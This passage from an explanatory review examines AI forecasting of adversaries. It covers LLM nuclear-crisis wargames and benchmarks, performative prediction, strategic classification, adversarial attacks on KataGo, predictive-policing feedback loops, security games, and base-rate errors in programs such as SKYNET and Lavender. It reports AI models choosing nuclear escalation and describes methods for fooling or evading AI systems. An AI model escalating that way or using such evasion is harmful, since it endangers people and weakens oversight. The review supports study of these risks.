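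Payne presents the average errors as results for open-ended games, but an appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because its count of about 650 forecasts is roughly what two players would make over 329 turns.

An average error of 85 points is hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Near the top, 85 points is less than one step, while near the bottom it is about the distance between a formal protest (3) and strikes deep inside the opponent's territory (90). A comparison with a simple forecaster, such as one that always expected the opponent to repeat its last move, would also help.

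The worst forecasting errors came when accuracy mattered most. In four deadline games that Payne describes, Claude or Gemini forecast a much milder action than the one GPT-5.2 was about to take.

| Scenario | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy cities (850) |
| Resource race | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) |
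| Regime survival | Gemini: maximum conventional effort (100) | Multiple nuclear strikes (725) |
| First strike | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

In the last two games, the simulation's random accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to full nuclear war. Gemini's forecasts would still have been badly wrong without the accidents, by 625 and 600 points.

Before the attack in the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might be hiding a real move towards a strategic strike, but it still forecast only a threat. In the standoff, Claude was far ahead with two turns left and took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Both forecasters relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint, which came from turns when it could still hope to recover later. As the deadline approached, it no longer had that hope. In the softmax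 formula, the value of restraint (Q) had changed, but the forecasters kept using the old value. Israeli analysts made a similar error in 1973, after Sadat's earlier threats had come to nothing.

Payne chose these games as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Across the tournament, between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

Payne also found cases of mirror-imaging, which he calls projection. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at nuclear signalling and beyond, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude could not control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 mostly kept its own actions in line with its signals. It did not consider that an opponent might deliberately go further than it had signalled, and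 it lost that game decisively.

Payne's reading is plausible, since Claude often used its written reasoning to defend going beyond what it had predicted or announced. But one misjudgement is weak evidence of projection, because GPT-5.2 might have made it for another reason, such as a tendency to explain any surprising behaviour as incompetence. A better test would be to change how GPT-5.2 itself played and check whether its explanations of Claude changed too.

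The tournament comes closer than the other studies to testing intent forecasts, because the models had to state forecasts that Payne could check. But they were forecasting the behaviour of other LLMs. No people played the same games, so the comparison with human behaviour rests on theories of international relations. Payne says such simulations will be useful only if researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people.

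### Real countries in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses the names of real countries. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons and whether to stop others from getting them. The researchers put different countries into the same scenario and asked eight models what the country should do. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

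In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, since every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Someone who plays a wargame once against an LLM therefore sees only one of several ways it might have played. If a model makes a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, an analyst who runs the scenario five times has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing it. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, because Gemini was the most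 consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

The share of nuclear options varied widely with the acting country. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show wargamers whether these differences come from knowledge of how each country behaves. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias for the same reason. The models do appear to use some real knowledge. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the models may also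 have picked up an exaggerated picture of North Korea from foreign commentary.

The benchmark also prompts models for advice. A model that advises North Korea to make a nuclear threat might not predict that North Korea would make one. The study therefore tests how models' recommendations vary, but it does not test any of the three claims about opponents.

### Why the studies disagree about aggression

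Payne found that 95% of games included at least one action scored as tactical nuclear use or higher, but nuclear use was very rare in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. Solopova and colleagues described the models they tested as stabilising and risk-averse. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the apparent contradiction.

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single responses. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one use. Payne's count also includes threats to destroy cities, because his scale places them above a limited nuclear strike.

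The menu of options also affects the results. Two of the five options in the benchmark's escalation scenarios were nuclear, whereas Lamparth's game had no nuclear options. A menu can also leave out what a model would prefer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on conditions. But models may not choose milder options even when they are available. Payne's menu included eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one.

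Payne's rules gave the models a reason to avoid concessions, since the side that escalated further usually gained territory. Each benchmark question stands alone, with no next turn and no score, so it lacks this incentive. An aggressive Red in a game like Payne's may be responding sensibly to the rules, and its aggression would then reflect the designer's choices more than the tendencies of the model or any real opponent.

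Deadlines had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. But the deadline games also used different scenarios. The first-strike scenario included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario included one that all options must be considered. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear options by only 4 percentage points, so wording of that kind may account for little of the change. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

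Other details of the prompt can increase or reduce escalation. In Lamparth's experiment, GPT-4 made more aggressive choices when it first simulated a discussion among the players than when it only stated the team's decision. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often after the researchers added the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because the top priority on the list was to protect American lives.

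Random accidents made Payne's results look more extreme than the models' choices were. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being raised by one to three steps, and only the player who took the action knew when this had happened. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. The tournament produced three full-scale nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game, and the other two happened when accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to that level. An accident can also provoke a deliberate response from an opponent who mistakes it for an intended attack, so excluding accidental moves from the count would not remove their whole effect.

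The choice of model affects the results even when everything else is the same. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models and counted attacks on civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. In the benchmark, GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE, although both are Chinese. Training on human ratings may explain some of these differences. That would fit the behaviour of Rivera's untuned model. Payne suspects that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, but he can't check without access to OpenAI's training data. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with newer versions.

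## What happens when the adversary reacts to the forecast

When officials act on a forecast of an adversary's intentions, the adversary may behave differently, because governments watch one another's moves and adjust. The next forecast then has to draw on the changed behaviour. Weather forecasts differ in this respect, as *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) points out, because carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining.

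Such feedback can take four forms. An opponent may change its behaviour to avoid detection, or it may plant misleading signs. It may also mistake the other side's precautions for preparations to attack, and arm itself in response. Finally, an agency may gather data mainly where its model already predicts trouble, and so learn little about other places. This last form can occur even if the opponent doesn't react, although an opponent that notices the blind spots can exploit them.

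### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of predictions that change what they predict because people act on them. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. This distribution depends on the model, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes it is fixed.

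A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property generally implies the other.

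Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes slightly, γ is how sharply the penalty curves around the best model, and β is how quickly the penalty's slope can change as the model or the data change. If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts a half or more and always 1 if it predicts less, so the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained. An army that attacked only when nobody expected an attack would cause the same pattern.

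### Two opponents, one forecast of 25%

Suppose a government raises its alert level in step with f, the forecast probability of attack, and that the alert frightens the opponent:

risk = 0.1 + 0.6f

Without an alert, the risk is 10%. A forecast of 10% leads to a small alert, which raises the risk to 16%. If analysts keep updating the forecast to match the new risk, the risk rises to 19.6%, then 21.8%, and levels off at 25%, because a forecast of 25% produces a risk of 25% (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25).

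Now suppose the opponent is more dangerous but the alert deters it:

risk = 0.4 − 0.6f

A forecast of 10% now leaves a risk of 34%. Raising the forecast to 34% brings the risk down to 19.6%, and lowering the forecast to 19.6% brings the risk back up to 28.2%. The swings shrink until the forecast again settles at 25%. With squared error as the penalty, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6 in both cases, so the theorem guarantees that the forecast settles in both.

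Both stable forecasts are calibrated, since an attack follows a quarter of the time. But cancelling the alert would cut the risk to 10% in the first case and raise it to 40% in the second. Analysts therefore can't tell from the forecaster's accuracy whether acting on the forecast helps. To find out, they would have to compare similar crises in which alert levels differed for reasons unrelated to the danger. Even that comparison could mislead them if it mixed the two kinds of opponent. With equal numbers of each, the average risk would be 25% at every alert level, and alerts would seem to make no difference.

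Under squared error, the performatively optimal forecast for the frightened opponent is 0%, although the true risk would then be 10%. For the opponent that alerts deter, it is about 32%, with a true risk of about 21%. A forecaster scored this way would do best by understating the first risk and overstating the second. In this example, those false forecasts would also reduce attacks, but the score rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are peaceful. If a forecast of 100% always provoked an attack, it would get a perfect score.

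*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to look for the optimal model directly, because a stable model can be far from optimal. These methods are useful to a bank that can watch thousands of loans, but a government facing a rare crisis would struggle to estimate the effect of its own forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever it is used. An opponent who learns from one crisis to the next breaks this assumption, so a forecast that had settled at 25% could stop being right even though the model hadn't changed.

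### Precautions that look like preparations

The example of the frightened opponent fits what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One government fears an attack and raises its readiness. The other sees the troops but doesn't recognise the fear that prompted the move, so it concludes that it may be the target and arms in turn. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The spiral arises from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe.

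The 1983 war scare began with the first of these steps, a NATO exercise and then a Soviet alert, but American forces did not raise their readiness in response. The episode is better evidence of how a spiral could start than of how close the two sides came to war.

Deterrence theorists reply that some governments do want to attack and will do so if they expect to win with few losses. Visible precautions raise the losses an attacker expects and show that the defender is ready to fight. On this view, a government that leaves its forces in barracks for fear of provoking anyone may invite the attack it hoped to avoid. Jervis compared this deterrence model with the spiral model, which is usually illustrated by the outbreak of war in 1914. The usual example of failed deterrence is the failure to stop Hitler in the 1930s.

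Jervis thought the choice between the models depended largely on what the opponent wanted. A single probability of attack does not show what the opponent wants, so a forecast that gave separate probabilities for a frightened opponent and an ambitious one would be more useful than a more precise estimate of the overall risk.

Some precautions carry less risk of a spiral. In a later article, Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Moving civilians into shelters or laying mines on one's own side of a border protects against an invasion but does little to help launch one. However, an opponent who expects a first strike might still see the shelters as preparation for retaliation.

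Automation could make precautions harder to interpret. If software raises an alert when a score crosses a threshold, the other side may assume that a leader ordered it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a mistake, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, when an AI system makes it than when a human does. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

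### Avoiding the signs an agency watches

When an agency acts on a forecast, it can reveal which signs it watches. The opponent then hides those signs, and the agency's past data no longer show what the opponent's preparations look like. This probably happened with India, which hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests after the United States protested earlier preparations in 1995.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can change how its case looks, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so it will bear any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. For example, if a school admitted pupils according to how many books their parents owned, parents would buy books just to get their children admitted.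 Jury wants to classify the original case correctly, so it chooses its rule with Contestant's response in mind.

Suppose invaders gather at least ten brigades at a border, harmless governments gather fewer, and either kind will hide up to three if that avoids an alarm. If the alarm goes off at ten visible brigades, an invader with ten will hide some and avoid it. Jury therefore sets the alarm at seven, the fewest that invader can show. A harmless government with nine brigades can still avoid the alarm by hiding three. This rule makes no mistakes, but only because harmless governments hide troops too. One that openly held an exercise with eight brigades would cause a false alarm.

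Finding a good rule is easy here because the cost of hiding is simple. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this type separable and give efficient methods for them. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

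*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that most work in this field assumes the opponent knows the rule exactly. That would rarely be true of an intelligence agency's warning model, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Every alert or diplomatic protest gives the opponent another decision to study. An agency could also choose at random among several rules. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the best random mixture sometimes beats the best fixed rule and never does worse, since opponents can't tell which rule they need to get around.

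### Planting misleading signs

An opponent can feed a forecaster reassuring evidence and attack once the target has relaxed, as Egypt did in 1973. A government has few chances to practise deceiving human analysts, but if it can get a copy of a computer model, it might be able to rehearse against it thousands of times.

This kind of practice has worked in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attackers could run KataGo on any position but could not see its internal settings. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97% of games against a version that plays better than any human.

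The attackers were not good at Go and lost even to amateurs. One got a weaker setting of KataGo to end the game too early. Another got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so searching more positions did not solve the problem. Human experts could learn this attack and use it without a computer.

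*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker no longer won any games. But after further training against this new version, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The second defence put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but one newly trained attacker won 90% of games against it, and another, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81%. The third defence, a different type of neural network, was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

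*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that its newer network design cut the known attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That improvement may not hold against a new attacker, because Tseng and colleagues' defences also worked well until somebody trained one. For the same reason, testing a warning system on famous past deceptions would reveal little about how it would handle one designed to fool it.

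A Go program is in some ways easier to attack than an intelligence agency's forecasting system. The attackers could play as often as they liked against a program that didn't change, and every game gave a clear result. A foreign government usually can't see an agency's forecast, its secret data or the people who check the output. But if the agency builds its system on a commercial or openly available model, an opponent can practise on the same model. Practising on a similar model might also work, because the Go attacks succeeded against similar programs that the attackers had never trained against.

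### Collecting data where the model points

An agency that expects trouble from one country will assign more satellites and analysts to it and find more suspicious activity, partly because it is looking harder. Adding those findings to the model raises the forecast risk, which justifies still more collection. People produced a similar loop through circular reporting in Operation RYAN.

The clearest numbers come from research on policing, which is only an analogy here. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one police officer. Each day a program sends the officer to one district, and it is more likely to choose the one with more recorded crime. Any crime the officer finds is added to the records. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the program eventually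 sends the officer only to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on luck and the starting records, so it doesn't reliably reflect that the districts are the same.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Sending officers in proportion to crime would have put 56.7% of patrols in the busier of two districts. When the records contained only crimes officers had found themselves, their model sent 100% there. Adding crimes residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

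One correction for predictive policing programs discounts crimes found in places that police visit often. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two districts, the program discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split between the districts. An intelligence agency could similarly count suspicious sightings per satellite pass instead of in total. But the correction assumes that officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate. The equivalent assumption for satellites fails if opponents know the schedule and hide things when a pass is due. The correction also can't help with places nobody watches, because no formula can recover evidence from them.

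Anti-poaching patrols face both problems. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) explains that the records cover only the poaching that rangers find, a small part of the total. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes a better test, in which rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls park visited areas they had rarely patrolled, without knowing which ones the model had rated high-risk. In early 2018, they found poaching in 47% of the high-risk squares they visited and 8% of the low-risk ones. They walked further in each high-risk square, but they still found poaching about four times as often per kilometre there.

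The paper suggests sending patrols to the areas where the model's predictions are least certain, to fill gaps in the data. However, its own patrol planner has a cautious setting that sends rangers to those areas less often. That setting should help rangers find more snares now, but it leaves the model without the data to improve its predictions for those areas next year. An agency that sends every satellite wherever a threat seems most likely also favors immediate detection over collecting data for later forecasts.

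### Planning for an attacker who watches

Security games avoid some of these problems by assuming from the start that the attacker is watching. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, describe the standard version, in which a defender has too few patrols to cover every target. The defender chooses how often to protect each one, and the attacker studies the pattern before deciding where to strike. If cᵢ is the chance that a patrol covers target i, the attacker's expected payoff there is:

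cᵢ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (payoff if uncovered)

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker strikes B and gets 1. If it guards A on 75% of days, chosen at random, and B on the rest, the attacker can expect only 0.75 at either terminal, and no other schedule is better for the defender. The defender doesn't have to predict which terminal the attacker will choose, but still has to estimate what each target is worth to the attacker, and mirror-imaging can distort that estimate.

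Los Angeles airport began using such a system, ARMOR, in 2007, and versions for air marshals and the Coast Guard followed. The airport police seized more guns and drugs after adopting ARMOR, and they used it for ten years. This is weak evidence about terrorism, because attacks were too rare to count and police may have seized more for other reasons.

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of scheduling patrols against fare dodgers on the Los Angeles Metro. Over 21 days, officers followed either a game-theoretic schedule or a random one that they could adjust using their own knowledge. They averaged 15.52 captures per 30 minutes with the game-theoretic schedule and 9.55 with the random one, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also held a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers, in which observers preferred the software's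 schedules to human ones on 11 of 12 questions. However, nobody staged an attack, and the software's schedules always came second, after the officers had already practised. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls the fare-dodging system the only one of these applications truly evaluated in the field, since researchers could not run controlled experiments on real terrorists.

Poaching data provide some support for deterrence. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studied patrols in two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. Grid squares that were patrolled more had less poaching later, after adjusting for rangers' current search effort. An increase of one standard deviation in past patrolling was associated with 4% to 26% lower odds of finding poaching, depending on the park and the period. In most comparisons, confiscated snares had a stronger effect than distance patrolled,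 perhaps because poachers notice missing snares more than they notice rangers. This fits the deterrence theorists' view that a precaution deters an opponent only if the opponent sees it.

Xu and colleagues also found more poaching in squares whose neighbours had more past detections, and concluded that poachers had moved to adjacent squares. That is plausible, but poaching may simply cluster in certain parts of a park. If poachers did move, a model that used data only from the patrolled square would overstate how much poaching the patrols had prevented.

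A warning also has to be believable. Perrault and colleagues describe drones that flash a light to tell poachers that someone has seen them. In the best strategy they found, a drone always flashes when rangers are nearby and sometimes flashes when they are not. If it bluffs too often, poachers learn to ignore it. Adversaries may also learn to ignore a government that goes on alert too often.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether the standard model suits every case. For example, an attacker may not watch the patrols at all. A more important limitation in a border crisis is that the model allows for deterrence but not provocation. Mobilising an army can frighten a neighbour into attacking, whereas extra patrols at an airport don't make ordinary passengers want to attack it. The model's successes therefore can't show whether deterrence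 or provocation would be stronger in a crisis between states.

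## False alarms and misses in counterterrorism prediction

Airport police can plan good patrols without knowing who might attack. Counterterrorism agencies also try to identify future attackers in populations where almost nobody is one.

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are plotting attacks. A test catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is:

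90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Suppose a test screens a million people, 100 of whom are plotters. It flags 90 of the plotters and misses the other ten. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. This is an excellent test by most standards, since it is 900 times more likely to flag a plotter than anyone else. But because only one person in 10,000 is a plotter, only about 8% of the people it flags are plotters. To raise that share to half, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

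People use "false positive rate" both for the share of innocent people a test flags (0.1% here) and for the share of flagged people who are innocent (92% here). An agency can truthfully quote a rate of 0.1% even when 92% of the people flagged to its investigators are innocent.

Gathering more data about each person can reduce false alarms, but only if the agency has enough known plotters to learn from. Suppose it has ten, and records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about everybody, each true of half the population and none related to terrorism. The chance that a given fact is true of all ten plotters is 1 in 1,024, so about one of the 1,000 will fit them all by luck. Recording more facts produces more of these coincidences. The next plotter may also be unlike the first ten. A program trained on hijackers might flag people taking flying lessons and miss a man buying fertiliser for a truck bomb.

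### The case against predictive data mining

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, made both arguments after American agencies became interested in searching large databases for likely terrorists. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that card companies have thousands of known frauds a year to learn from and retailers have millions of past purchases, yet over 90% of the people retailers target using this data don't buy anything. A wasted advertisement costs about a dollar, while a false terrorism lead takes up investigators' time and may put an innocent person under surveillance.

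Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and the attackers planned each one differently, so Jonas and Harper concluded that there was no pattern to learn. They also rejected investigating anyone whose behaviour was unusual, because terrorists could avoid detection by acting as normally as possible.

Jonas and Harper's main example was a search by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong. However, 1,200 names picked at random from 300 million people would almost certainly have included no hijackers, so this would have been an extraordinarily good shortlist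 if Asher had made it before the attacks. He made it when the attackers and their methods were already known, so it is very weak evidence that he could have produced such a list in advance.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The CIA had linked two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, to al-Qaeda long before the attacks. Both had California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card with them or with one another. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, who had 30 days to open a case.

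### Ranking, links and repeated tests

A month later, Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied to Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that even a very accurate test for something so rare would produce mostly false alarms. But he thought a sensible agency would use the first test to decide whom to look at next, rather than run one test on everybody and treat everyone it flagged as a terrorist.

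In the opening example, suppose investigators give the 1,090 flagged people a second test, which catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This leaves 81 plotters and about ten innocent people, so 89% of those still flagged are plotters. This improvement depends on the second test using different evidence. If both tests rely on the same phone records, whatever made an innocent person look guilty the first time will probably do so again. The second test also raises the number of missed plotters from ten to 19, though Taipale expected investigators to recover some of them by following links from the plotters they had found. He cited promising research on model systems and acknowledged that real systems needed more testing.

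Because there are so few past attacks to learn from, Taipale proposed that programs learn from far more common activities that come before attacks, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. But most identity thieves are not terrorists, so the base-rate problem returns when an agency tries to work out which thieves are planning an attack.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Both wanted to follow links from known suspects, and Taipale quoted an earlier blog post in which Jonas himself called data mining useful for deciding which existing leads to pursue first. They still disagreed about whether a statistical pattern is worth pursuing when no known suspect is connected to it. That depends heavily on the follow-up involved, since checking 1,000 names against another database takes far less work than following 1,000 people.

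Taipale also suggested using predictions to protect particular places and likely targets without naming individuals. Few results from any of these uses are public. Harper (2007) told the Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* that secrecy made it hard to tell which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

*SKYNET* (2012), a leaked presentation from America's National Security Agency (NSA), gives unusually detailed figures for one such program. The NSA wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders among about 55 million phone numbers in Pakistan. It knew of seven phones used by couriers, and looked for other people with similar phone use and travel.

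To test the program, the NSA hid each of the seven phones in turn, trained the program on the rest, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden phone from 100,000 random Pakistani numbers. The false alarm rates here are all for a setting that misses half the couriers. The first version compared each phone with the average courier phone and wrongly flagged 20% of the random numbers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18%. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut it further, to 0.008%.

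A false positive rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million people, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). At 0.008%, the number falls to 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 undiscovered couriers, the version with the lower rate would find 50 of them, and about 1% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

Even these estimates are uncertain, because they rest on very few cases. A false alarm rate of 0.008% among 100,000 numbers means eight phones. The test included only seven couriers, so catching about half of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The extra training examples also lowered one of the NSA's scores, the average of 1 ÷ rank over the hidden couriers, from about 1/10 to 1/14. This score is higher when the couriers appear nearer the top of the list.

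SKYNET did better at ranking leads. The NSA was already monitoring six of the 100 phone numbers that SKYNET scored highest, 46 times as many as chance would produce. But a monitored phone isn't necessarily a courier's, and the program may have detected the same travel habits that first drew the analysts' attention.

Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who objected that there were very few known terrorists to learn from. He also said the results would be far too optimistic if the NSA had tested the program on its own training records. The NSA held each of the seven phones out of training, so the objection about testing doesn't apply to them. The shortage of known terrorists is harder to answer. A better algorithm would not remove it, and Ball considered the random forest a good one, according to SC Magazine.

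SKYNET used a person's phone activity to estimate their role, not whether they were planning an attack or even sympathised with al-Qaeda. It flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that nobody outside the NSA knows what it did with the results, although some coverage suggested that the program had led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes.

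### Lavender and the meaning of 90%

Israel's Lavender program also predicts who belongs to a militant group, though with much graver reported consequences. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

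According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the program probably learns from a small group of people whom the army already suspects and looks for others who resemble them. This account is based partly on a public presentation by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. Possible signs include being in a chat group with a suspect and changing phones often. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) explains that everyone in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 for membership of an armed group or closeness to one. Officers set the threshold above which a person becomes a target. Closeness is a much looser test than membership, and Fortune (2024) reports that the training data included some civil defence workers.

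Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%. According to Ynet, the intelligence unit calculated the 90% accuracy figure by checking a random sample of the program's predictions. If the sample came from people Lavender had marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked in error. In that case, the 90% would be far better than the 8% in the opening example, which is possible because membership is much more common than plotting. Hamas's armed wing had perhaps 30,000 fighters in a population of just over two million, or more than one person in 100.

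The figure also does not measure how many militants the program missed, because it comes from checking a sample of marked people. The figure depends on who counted as a militant and on the threshold at the time. Lowering the threshold to produce more targets would normally lower the accuracy. A 20-second check of a target's sex would catch women marked by mistake but almost none of the wrongly marked men. Such a brief check also does little to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

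The Israeli army disputes most of this account. The IDF told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham co-directed. The IDF rejected the film's testimony as anonymous and impossible to verify. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer rebuttal, in which the army again denied letting AI select targets.

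The Unit 8200 presentation described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such AI system exists. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. How officers used it is much less certain, because officers under pressure can ignore a rule requiring independent checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

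### Forecasting what a group will do

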